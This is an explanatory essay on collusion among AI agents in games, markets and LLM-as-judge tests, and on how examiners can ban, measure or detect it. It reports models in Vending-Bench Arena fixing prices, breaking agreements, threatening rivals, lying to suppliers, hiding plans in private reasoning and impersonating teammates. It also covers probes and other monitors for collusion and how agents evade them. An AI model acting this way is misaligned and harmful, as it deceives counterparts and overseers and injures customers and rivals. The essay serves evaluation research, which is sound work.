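An alliance among sellers can help a rival seller outside it, as in the supply-chain simulations. An auction simulation described in a forum post has three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel. Comparing runs with and without the chat isolates the effect of communication, but offering competitors a chat may also suggest that they should use it to coordinate. A forum post is weaker evidence than a full research paper. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, by Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), is a related study of auctions in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Zeng and Rudzicz cite it as showing that language models acting as sellers can coordinate.

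Suppose three sellers each have one item that cost them 4, and three buyers will each pay up to 10. If they all trade at 7, everyone gains 3. If sellers A and B agree in the chat to ask for 9 and find buyers at that price, they gain 5 each and their buyers gain only 1. The third seller, C, can ask for 8.90 without joining the agreement and gain 4.90, which leaves its buyer 1.10. C's score then overstates its skill, and all three buyers score lower than before although they are no less able. If A and B are buyers who agree to bid low, C, as a seller, may be worse off instead.

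An examiner who runs such an auction should therefore report results separately for buyers and sellers, and for sellers inside and outside the chat. The average over all participants could stay the same while the alliance moves points from one group to another. In this example, the six participants gain a total of 18 points both before and after the agreement.

### Systems that grade one another

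Some tests ask language models to judge each other's answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by other models and people. Related models may also favour each other's outputs, which can put a third model at a disadvantage even without any intent to harm it.

Suppose A, B and C are equally good, and the remaining model judges each pair of answers. With neutral judges, each model wins half its comparisons. Now suppose A and B belong to the same family and each prefers the other's answer to C's 60 per cent of the time, while C judges fairly. A and B then each win 55 per cent of their comparisons, and C wins 40 per cent. This meets the conditions for weak collusion, because two systems gain and a third loses relative to neutral judging. If A favoured only its own answers, only A would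 benefit, so there would be no collusion in this sense.

A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better, so *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) separates harmless from harmful self-preference. A judge's choice of its own answer is harmful if the competitor's answer is objectively better, for example according to expert annotation. The paper studies five judges from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, each comparing two answers at a time. Its definition isolates clear errors in the judge's favour, but misses bias between equally good answers and bias in tasks with no objective standard, such as essay writing.

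*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, compares judges with people and with other judges. Suppose people prefer a model's answers in 50 per cent of comparisons, a related judge prefers them in 62 per cent, and six unrelated judges prefer them in 55 per cent on average. The related judge is 12 points above the human figure and the unrelated judges are 5 points above it. Subtracting the 5 points removes the effect of tastes that all judges share and leaves a measured self-preference of 7 points. In the actual results, the measure was positive for most pairs of related models and most grading criteria.

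This comparison does not show why a judge favours related models. It may recognise their writing, or it may share their habits and prefer the same style without recognising it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) makes this distinction by defining self-preference and self-recognition separately. Disguising who wrote an answer should reduce the favouritism if the judge recognises the writing. If the judge only prefers the style, the disguise helps only if it also removes that style.

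Knowing its own name may also influence a model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked three models to match positive and negative words with themselves or a competitor. All three favoured themselves on their public websites, but GPT-4o showed no significant preference through its API. The paper suggests that this version may not know which model it is. The prompts asked for word associations with named models, so they tested attitudes to a name, not the grading of answers. The results still give an examiner a reason to remove names before asking models to judge.

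An examiner can measure the harm to a third contestant, C, more easily when the other models are judges than when they are opponents in a game like Diplomacy, where replacing an opponent changes the whole game. Replacing a judge doesn't change C's answers, so the examiner can have people or unrelated judges regrade them and see how many points C lost because of the original judges.

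## Collusion observed when language models compete

Zeng and Rudzicz offered models a secret tool, and Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel. In open contests, all entrants can message each other from the start, and any pact originates with the models. In Vending-Bench Arena, run by the AI testing company Andon Labs, language models have repeatedly made price agreements and then broken them.

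### How Vending-Bench Arena works

The Arena was developed from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which tests one system at a time. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Its score is its bank balance at the end.

In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location, so they compete for the same customers. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. According to the technology site TechFeed, the models in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. They could report each other to the management, which never stepped in. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that every report got the same automatic reply, and that each model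 was told to make more money than the others.

That instruction matters for collusion because a cartel that raises every balance by the same amount puts no model ahead. A model trying to finish first therefore has a reason to join the cartel and then cheat.

### Which price agreements hurt a third seller

A hypothetical market shows who gains from each kind of agreement. Three vending machines, A, B and C, sell a total of 90 drinks a day, and each drink costs the seller $1.50. Customers buy from the cheapest machine and split equally between machines tied for the lowest price. This is close to the Arena, where customers almost always pick the cheapest option.

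| Prices | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete at $1.60 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| All three keep to $2.15 | 19.50 | 19.50 | 19.50 |
| A and B keep to $2.15, C charges $2.14 | 0 | 0 | 57.60 |
| A and B charge $2.14, C keeps to $2.15 | 28.80 | 28.80 | 0 |
| A charges $2.14, B and C keep to $2.15 | 57.60 | 0 | 0 |

*Profit per day in dollars.*

A cartel of all three raises every balance equally, here from $3.00 to $19.50 a day, so it distorts only comparisons with other line-ups.

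If A and B agree on a high price and leave C out, C gains, as the rival seller did in the auction example. A and B harm C only if C still believes in an agreement that they have dropped. They then earn more than they would if all three kept the agreement, and C earns nothing, which meets the conditions for weak collusion. The scores would be the same if A and B had each decided separately to cheat, so an examiner needs the messages or the models' reasoning to tell whether they planned it together.

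### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The website Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold them snacks at a large markup when they were desperate for stock. Those tactics hurt the rivals more directly than the cartel did, but they were not collusion, because Opus 4.6 needed no partner for them.

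Futurism gives a balance of about $8,000 for Opus 4.6, but that is an average of five runs in the single-system test, so it doesn't show whether the cartel was profitable.

In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena. According to *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in that comparison, but he was citing results from Andon Labs, whose later posts also describe Opus 4.7 as deceptive.

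Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports price-fixing and agreements to divide the market. In one game, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed to raise the prices of its main drinks, raised them by about 34 per cent, and noted that it had confirmed the collusion with both other parties. It often threatened a price war against anyone who charged less than the agreed price. In one message, it wrote that it and an operator called Jordan had far deeper reserves than Eastport, another business, which "would bleed out first". A cartel of all the competitors can thus contain a pact to punish one of them if it breaks the agreement.

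Opus 4.8 nevertheless finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found ordinary reasons for its poor results. The model paid fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much as Opus 4.7 did, accepted supply prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and did not lower the price even when sales stopped.

The June round gives the clearest case of a pact that left one entrant out. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games among Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5, which finished last, was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none, so any working cartel consisted of the two Claude models.

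This result is what we would expect from the invented market when two sellers hold prices up and a third can undercut them. It is not proof, because Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 in the single-system test, where it had no rivals to collude with. But the round does not support the idea that two price-fixers must push the outsider down the ranking.

Five games are too few to estimate how often a model colludes. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

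Models may coordinate without a written agreement. NeuronFeed describes a game in which Fable 5 refused by email to join any price agreement. In its private reasoning, it planned to match its competitors' higher prices because undercutting them would leave everyone with less profit. An examiner who read only the emails would record a refusal, although the effect on prices could be the same as if the model had accepted.

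### The July 2026 round

In July, Claude Opus 5 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechFeed, summarising an article by RuntimeWire, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won, which is consistent with these figures.

Several press reports give a very different figure, which they mistakenly take from the single-system test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished the three-model contest with the highest average balance, $11,182, and TechRepublic gives the same number for a year of "competitive vending machine operation". Andon Labs' leaderboard for the single-system test lists Opus 5 at $11,181.87, averaged over five runs, and both TechFeed and the business magazine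 Inc. Russia report that figure separately from the Arena results. The mistake makes the model that broke the most agreements look like the winner.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement, a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others had accepted, it cut its own price to $2.14. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 as well. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

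Later, Opus 5 suggested that each operator sell different products. It turned down another proposed minimum price on the grounds that it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It offered a truce in the price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting rivals on the most profitable items. It also started a wholesale business, offering rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices and threatening a price war if they refused.

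Over the six games of the round, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. That is more than two per game, so these cartels were often unstable. In the invented market, a seller who undercuts the others by one cent earns $57.60 a day instead of $19.50, but only until they notice. Once all three charge $2.14, each earns $19.20, almost as much as before the price cut, so the other two lose income mainly in the days before they respond.

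According to TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, an unusually long delay, while both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi K3. The effect was the same as in the fourth row of the table above, where C keeps its word and sells nothing. But TechFeed mentions no agreement between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to exclude Kimi K3, and each had its own reason to charge less.

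GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, reportedly took a different approach and posed as a rival's teammate. Pseudonyms make this possible because a model cannot check who is writing to it. A model loses out if it believes the false teammate and shares its suppliers or prices. Models can partly protect themselves by watching how a supposed ally behaves, as Southampton's helpers did.

### Did collusion put Kimi K3 last?

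The published results do not show that a broken agreement caused Kimi K3 to finish about $3,800 behind Opus 5. At Opus 5's average rate, a week of trading is worth about $130, so even a week without any sales would explain only a small part of the gap. Losing income early in the year could do more damage, because a model short of cash can't buy as much stock, and other broken agreements may have added to the loss. Or Kimi K3 may simply have been worse at running the business, as Opus 4.8 was.

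Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, reports a newer Arena round in which none of the three models colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. All three models in the newer round still earned less in the Arena than they did alone, so a low balance there is normal even without collusion.

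| Model | Round | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

*Final balances. The Arena figures for July are from TechFeed, the rest from Andon Labs.*

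GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rivals colluded, lost about the same share of its income as GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, whose rivals did not. Opus 5 lost the most, although it broke the most agreements. The same calculation for Kimi K3 would show whether it lost more than the others from having competitors, but not whether a pact was the reason, because honest price competition also lowers balances.

The September round cannot serve as the missing comparison either, because it used different models. Its three balances add up to about $26,600, against $17,600 in July, but the newer models may be better at the job, so the difference does not show that collusion made everyone poorer.

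To find the cause, an examiner would have to run Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 again without price agreements. Switching off email between them would be simplest, but it would also stop them from trading with each other, so it would be better to block only messages about prices or about who sells what. If Kimi K3's balance rose sharply in those runs while its rivals' fell, collusion would be the likely cause. If all three balances fell, the agreements had mostly worked as a cartel against the customers. A second set of runs could replace Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol one at a time with a reference opponent to measure their joint effect on Kimi K3.

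Six games with agreements and six without might be too few to detect the agreements' effect on Kimi K3's balance. Andon Labs' leaderboard gives a margin for only one model's average, $1,338 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is the typical spread between single runs, and Kimi K3's balance varies as much in the Arena, the twelve games could detect an effect of about $1,500 or more. If it is the standard error of the five-run average, single runs vary more than twice as much, and the effect would have to be about $3,500, nearly the whole gap between Kimi K3 and second place, to be detectable.

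### Blocking the leader in the Step Race

In Lech Mazur's Step Race, a game for three language models, two players can stop the third directly, whereas in a market they can hurt it only through prices and customers. The models talk in public, then each secretly picks 1, 3 or 5. Each player moves forward by the number it picked, but players who picked the same number don't move. The first to reach the finish line wins.

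If all three pick at random, a player's number differs from both others with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, so the player advances 4/9 × 3 = 4/3 steps per turn on average.

Suppose A always picks 3 and B always picks 5. If C picks 3 or 5, it collides with one of them and stays put while the other moves on. If C picks 1, it moves one step, but A moves three and B moves five. C can never get ahead of either of them, so its guaranteed value is zero, as in the naming game. A and B don't need to keep their strategy secret, because knowing it only lets C decide which of them wins, by colliding with the other.

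Alliances against a leader are more limited. Suppose C is ahead, and A and B try to stop it from winning on the next turn.

| Steps C needs | Numbers that would win | What A and B must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 5 | One of them picks 5 |
| 2 or 3 | 3 and 5 | One picks 3, the other picks 5 |
| 1 | 1, 3 and 5 | They cannot cover every number |

When C needs four or five steps, one blocker is enough, and A and B may each prefer that the other do it. If A blocks with 5 and C also picks 5, both stand still while B advances. If A and B both try to block, neither gets ahead of the other. They can solve this problem by agreeing on who should block, and the agreement works even though C can hear it.

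When C needs only one step, talking publicly puts A and B at a disadvantage. If A announces 3 and B announces 5, C picks 1 and wins. C can also pick at random, which gives it at least a one-in-three chance of winning on that turn whatever the other two do. A and B can hold that chance to exactly a third only if they secretly draw which number to leave open. If they have to randomise independently, the lowest they can hold it to is about 38 per cent. A picks 3 with probability 0.62 and 5 otherwise, while B picks 1 with probability 0.62 and 5 otherwise. C then wins with probability 0.38 whichever number it picks.

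Forming alliances is part of the skill this game tests, so the score is misleading only when A and B block C whenever it leads but never block each other. An examiner can check by comparing how often each player blocks each of the other two when they are in the same position. Such a pattern would show that C faced a harder race than A and B did, though not whether A and B had planned it.

### So Long Sucker and Diplomacy

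In So Long Sucker, a player must betray others to win. Nash and Shapley, whose three-player poker appears above, invented the game in 1950 with Mel Hausner and Martin Shubik. Four players each start with chips of their own colour and take turns adding chips to piles, which they can capture. A player who has no chips left when its turn comes is out unless another player gives it one. The last player left wins. Players may make any agreements, but the rules don't enforce them.

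Two players can therefore eliminate a third by refusing to rescue it, but either can save it even if the other objects. Because only one player can win, every alliance must end before the game does, and each partner has a reason to end it before the other does. This gives C some protection when language models play for themselves, but not when A and B count a win by either as a success, for example because one developer entered both. If such a pair won 80 per cent of the games, C and the fourth player would win an average of 10 per cent each, instead of an equal share of 25.

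In 2025, Alex Duffy organised games of Diplomacy between language models for the publisher Every. Unlike the earlier programs in no-press Diplomacy, these models could negotiate in words. OpenAI's o3 won most often, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only other model to win. Duffy describes one game in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when o3 organised a secret coalition against it. Claude Opus 4, until then Gemini's ally, joined after o3 promised a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. The coalition stopped Gemini, and o3 then eliminated Opus 4 and won.

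Gemini had almost won that game before the coalition formed, so its loss is weak evidence about its skill at planning moves. The loss may reflect its skill at keeping an ally, which Diplomacy also tests. Opus 4 probably did worse by joining the coalition than it would have by staying loyal, so the alliance that decided the game doesn't meet Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion, which requires every colluder to gain.

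## Whether to ban, allow, separate or measure collusion

The coalition that o3 organised in Diplomacy was ordinary play, but a similar pact in a poker contest could get both programs disqualified. An examiner can ban collusion, permit it, test it in a separate track, or leave play unrestricted and measure how much a suspected pair changes the other scores. The best choice depends on what the test is for and which rules the examiner can enforce.

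### What contest rules say

HPI Showdown's *Honor Code*, written for a student contest between poker programs, bans collusion, which it defines as two or more programs working together in any capacity to manipulate outcomes. Its examples include losing on purpose, coordinating against other competitors, and sharing strategies in a way that unfairly benefits particular programs. The organisers can exclude a team from the contest, its prizes and future events.

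The code adds that development teams may still collaborate. The Lemonade Stand Game had the reverse rule in 2012, when programs could collude but teams were not to discuss the game. Two HPI teams that work together could build matching plans into their programs, and the organisers would have to decide whether the shared strategy was unfair. The lemonade organisers didn't have to judge alliances between programs, but they had to trust teams not to talk in private.

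The Annual Computer Poker Competition used other safeguards. AAAI (2010), the AI association that hosted it, named an arbiter to verify its fairness. The call for the *2015 three-player Kuhn competition* required every entrant to submit source code. An inspector could find an instruction to help a named partner, but some harmful play is hard to recognize in code. For example, in three-player Kuhn poker, a program in the second seat can follow an equilibrium and still move chips from player 1 to player 3 by betting often with weak cards.

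The competition's scoring could also limit the damage from a program that gave chips away. *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) describes a no-limit event of two-player matches in which the organisers repeatedly removed the weakest program and recalculated the averages.

| Program | Against all opponents | Without Ballarat | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2-Beta | +1.378 | −0.618 | 3 |
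| BluffBot 3.0 | +1.023 | +0.251 | 2 |
| Hyperborean08 | +0.954 | +0.367 | 1 |
| Ballarat | −3.355 | – | 4 |

*Average winnings in small bets per hand.*

Tartanian2-Beta won the most overall but lost to both of its stronger rivals. Judging from the averages, it won about 5.4 small bets a hand from Ballarat, compared with about 2.1 for Hyperborean08. Nothing suggests that Ballarat helped it on purpose, but a deliberate helper would have raised its total winnings in the same way, and elimination would have removed that gain. As in the Connect-4 contest, elimination works only if the helper ranks low enough to drop out early.

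The 2008 competition also had a six-player event, in which the Technical University of Darmstadt entered two programs. The discussion in *Proposal for 6-player no-limit Texas Hold'em event at 2016 ACPC* (2015), a forum post by sganzfri, covers blinds, computing time and seating, but not collusion. One team asked for a ranking by winnings alone, for simplicity, which would have removed the protection that elimination provides.

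Some contests put people and AI systems in the same game. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Gameplay Rules* allow players to communicate only through the official chat, so that the AI players have the same information as the people. Players appear under anonymous names and refer to each other by seat number. These rules don't prevent players from forming an alliance in the chat, but they make it harder to use one formed before the game.

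### When a ban can deter

A ban suits a leaderboard that should show how well each system plays by itself, because points that A gives to B don't measure B's skill. A ban also avoids disputes like the one that followed the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma contest, whose rules did not exclude Southampton's entry.

A ban on collusion is hard to enforce. Partners in online bridge can tell each other their cards by telephone, and Yan's *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge* considers this very hard, if not impossible, to prevent. A ban on tacit coordination is even harder to enforce, because there is no agreement for a rule to forbid.

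A ban can still deter collusion if the organiser catches only some of it. Suppose a designer's two programs have a joint chance h of winning the title honestly and k if they collude. If the organiser catches and disqualifies colluders with probability q, collusion pays only when

(1 − q)k > h, or q < 1 − h/k.

In the three-entrant circle with equal chances, h is 2/3 and k is 1, so catching one colluding pair in three removes the gain from collusion. But if h is zero, the designer has no honest chance of winning to lose, so collusion improves the designer's expected result for any q below 1. The threat of exclusion from future events therefore matters most for designers whose programs could not win honestly.

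Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, examine how five kinds of measures against human cartels might work for AI: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. They warn that a developer could evade a sanction by slightly changing a banned model and releasing it under a new name. An organiser can exclude the developer instead, but may punish it for coordination it never planned.

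Sanctions can work well during training. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to collude much less when they were penalized for charging above the market average. A finished system can't learn from a deduction from its final test score, but the deduction can correct the ranking.

Leniency is a riskier idea for a test. Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member that confesses, and Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding the first AI agent that abandons a pact and reports it, though they warn of false and strategic reports. In Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, undercut it first, and then asked the management to punish Opus 5 for doing the same. Under a leniency rule, the examiner would have rewarded the model that set up the cartel.

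### Permission and the advantage of numbers

Allowing collusion removes the need to prove that the systems had an agreement. It also suits games like Diplomacy, where finding and keeping allies is part of the skill being tested.

A developer with many entries can supply its own allies, which the other entrants have no chance to win over. Suppose an examiner draws three-player line-ups at random from 20 programs. If a developer enters two of them, each meets its partner in 11 per cent of its line-ups. With five entries, each meets at least one ally in 39 per cent, and with ten, in 74 per cent.

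An examiner can keep most of the benefit of allowing collusion by permitting alliances during play but limiting each developer to one entry, as the Lemonade Stand Game did. Each program then has to find partners among other developers' programs. This is fair as long as the programs are independent of each other, which is less certain when several are built on the same language model.

### What separate tracks cost

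Separate tracks let an examiner study individual play and teamwork without mixing them in one score. Course material from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describes a team version of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. Teammates may share private randomness before the game but may not communicate in any other way. This is the envelope method that Farina describes, but used openly, so the examiner knows who the partners are and does not have to detect collusion.

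Running separate individual and team tracks takes four times as many line-ups as running the individual track alone. With ten systems, the individual track needs 120 line-ups, one for each possible trio. The team track needs another 360, because each trio contains three pairs, and each pair is tested as a team against the third system.

The Supply Chain Management League also had trouble attracting entrants to its collusion track. That is less of a problem for an examiner of language models, who can run the same models in both tracks and pay only for the extra games. A second track does not keep secret alliances out of the individual one, because a designer who wants to win there still has the same reason to collude. The individual track therefore also needs a ban or some other protection.

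### Reporting the score with and without the pair

An examiner can instead let the systems play freely and report a third system's score both against the suspected pair and against reference opponents. In the earlier example of the joint effect J, C averaged 33 against two reference opponents and 10 against A and B. Publishing both figures, along with those for A and B separately, shows readers how much the pair lowers C's score. This method requires no proof of intent and covers tacit coordination, which a ban cannot prevent.

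The main difficulty is noise. sganzfri quotes a typical standard deviation of 90 big blinds per 100 hands for six-player no-limit hold'em. If programs' results vary as much, an examiner needs about 130,000 hands in each of the four line-ups to detect a J of −10 big blinds per 100 hands at two standard errors. Simple programs can play the resulting half a million hands with little computation, but language models that reason at length before each move cannot.

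An examiner can run fewer games by screening existing records for suspicious pairs and testing only those pairs in new line-ups. The new games are necessary because a pair that stands out among hundreds may do so partly by luck.

Measuring collusion also does not determine who should win a contest. If C ranks fifth with the colluding pair present and third without it, a research report can give both ranks, but a contest with one prize needs a rule, set in advance, for which rank counts.

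### Safeguards and how programs get round them

A limit of one entry per developer stops the simplest alliances. Entrants may get around it by using false names, as Slany and Kienreich did, or by making a deal with another developer. Game AI Forum's *Rules of the 13th Computer Games Championship* also let the tournament director declare a program invalid if it is a close derivative of another, for example because it plays nearly all the same moves. This rule catches clones but not a leader and its helpers, which play differently by design.

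Separate developers may also enter closely related systems. *Competition Rules*, for a strategy-game contest between language-model agents, lets teams use any model available at tournament time, so two independent teams could use the same model. Idowu and colleagues cite research by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models. An examiner could therefore limit how many agents in a line-up use the same underlying model.

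Pseudonyms stop a system from choosing a partner by name. Idowu and colleagues suggest changing them over time so that systems cannot build lasting partnerships. But programs can still recognise each other by a handshake, as Southampton's did. Pseudonyms also make impersonation easier, as when GLM-5 posed as a rival's teammate.

Random seating spreads the effect of a small alliance over many line-ups, but it protects less as the alliance grows. Within a line-up of three players, an examiner has to use all six seating orders to give every player the same neighbours equally often. Moving every player along by one seat produces only three of those orders. If A sits directly before B in one of them, it does so in all three, except that play may begin between them.

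Poker organisers can also replay the same cards with the seats swapped. This cancels much of the luck of the deal, which makes comparisons of results with and without a suspected pair more precise. It does not remove the effect of collusion, because the pair can collude in every replay.

A ban on messages makes it harder for AI systems to form agreements during play, but it does not hinder plans made beforehand. HPI Showdown isolates each program in its own container, forbids internet access and lets programs compute only when the server sends a command. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may still signal through the timing or order of their actions. Isolation can also fail. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents under test had communicated with each other. In a test of negotiation, a ban on messages would also stop agents from using the ability that the examiner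 wants to measure.

Reference opponents give the most complete protection. If they fill the other seats in every game that counts towards C's score, A and B cannot affect that score. However, the score measures only how well C plays against those opponents. Developers who know the opponents can tune their systems to beat them, so an examiner has to keep the opponents secret or replace them regularly.

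### Finding suspicious pairs in game records

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, developed a way to screen for collusion without describing in advance what it looks like. The method requires an estimate of how much player j should expect to win after a given sequence of moves. Adding up the changes in this estimate each time player k acts gives k's total effect on j over a game.

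| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

*An example from Mazrooei and colleagues, with one misprinted value corrected.*

A and B both lost this game because of bad cards, yet each helped the other and hurt C. Their total impact score is the sum of their effects on themselves and each other, −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. Their marginal impact score is found by subtracting each player's effect on C from its effect on its partner, then adding the two results, (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33. Both scores are negative for the other two pairs.

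Mazrooei and colleagues had no records of human games with known colluders, so they built 14 poker programs and ran a million hands with every possible trio. The programs included a strong and a weak colluding pair, whose members valued each other's winnings at 90 per cent of their own. Both pairs ranked among the top four of all 91 pairs with either of the two scores and either of the two sets of value estimates. The method detected the weak pair even though both members lost money overall.

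The method also flagged innocent programs. Some of the 14 always played as if they were allied with the player on their right or left, whoever that was. With both sets of value estimates, one pair of these programs had a higher marginal impact score than the strong colluders. An examiner can therefore use the method to decide which pairs to investigate, but not to prove that they intended to collude. The method also needs good value estimates, which are available for small poker games but much harder to obtain for open-ended negotiation.

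Shooting games have a simpler sign of collusion, called soft play, in which allies avoid hitting each other. In *Soft Play Detection in Shooter Games Using Hit Matrix Analysis* (2015), Laasonen and Smed simulated an eight-player game in which players collect pills and can freeze each other by shooting. They counted who hit whom and used clustering algorithms to look for groups with few hits among themselves.

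When two equally skilled players never shot each other, the results imply that the pair won 22 of 50 games, compared with an expected 12.5 without collusion. Most of the algorithms usually detected the pair. When the allies had varied skills and shot each other about half as readily as they shot outsiders, the algorithms failed to detect them. But the pair won only 11 of 50 games, so hiding the collusion also removed its benefit, at least in terms of wins.

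Laasonen and Smed did not test whether the algorithms could tell when a game had no colluders, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They also did not account for skill, so a poor player that rarely hits anyone may look like an ally. An examiner would need to compare a player's hits on a suspected partner with its hits on opponents that were equally easy to reach.

### What collusion probes read

When the systems are language models, an examiner with access to their internal activations can detect collusion with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. Rose and colleagues reported nearly perfect detection with this approach. However, every colluder in their tests had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction.

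Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the instruction to collude and refused it. Groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision in public for four rounds and then voted. Some were secretly instructed to steer the group towards the worse option. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen non-colluder. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

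The published method scored 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, no better than chance. The researchers then trained two more probes. One had refusers among its negative examples, and the other was trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen whether to collude.

| Comparison | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, instruction visible | 1.00 | 0.93 |
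| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose not to | 0.86 | 0.98 |

*AUROC for individual agents, from Mohsin and Rahman.*

The probe trained with refusers seemed perfect until the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed. It also flagged 59 per cent of cases in which agents told to collude took no step towards doing so. In an open contest, such a probe might wrongly flag a system that was invited to collude and refused.

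The probe trained on free choices is more promising, because it still detected some difference after the instruction was removed. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of innocent discussions, it caught 45 per cent of attempts to collude. If one discussion in twenty involved collusion, about 30 per cent of its alarms would be false. The probe is therefore useful for choosing which games to inspect, but too unreliable for disqualifying anyone.

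Detection in the test also depended on when scoring took place. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but could detect nothing before it. Reading the discussion helped little, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued for that option in public.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to pursue a collusive goal without being instructed to. Their probes recognised these agents almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, though they may have been detecting other effects of the extra training rather than collusion. The experiments covered committee votes and code reviews, so they do not show how well probes would work in competitive games. Probes also do not measure how many points a third system lost because of collusion.

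### Matching the policy to the purpose

To rank systems by individual ability, an examiner should ban prearranged alliances, allow one entry per developer and base the main score on games against varied reference opponents. Games between entrants can serve as a check. If C does much worse against A and B together than their separate effects predict, the examiner can investigate before publishing a ranking that includes those games.

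Allowing collusion is better for measuring social skill, provided that each system starts without a guaranteed ally and potential partners can refuse it. The examiner should report both how often a system found a partner and how much it earned, because a predictable program can attract partners without being good at choosing them. Teams with known partners should compete in a separate track.

Measuring collusion is most useful for predicting how a system will do in deployment. Suppose C will trade in a market where its rivals sometimes coordinate, and it earns 20 a day when they compete and 12 when they coordinate. If the examiner expects coordination on a quarter of days, the best forecast is 18 a day. A test that prevented all collusion would overestimate this at 20, and one in which the rivals always colluded would underestimate it at 12. With both scores, a user who expects a different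 rate of coordination can recalculate the forecast.
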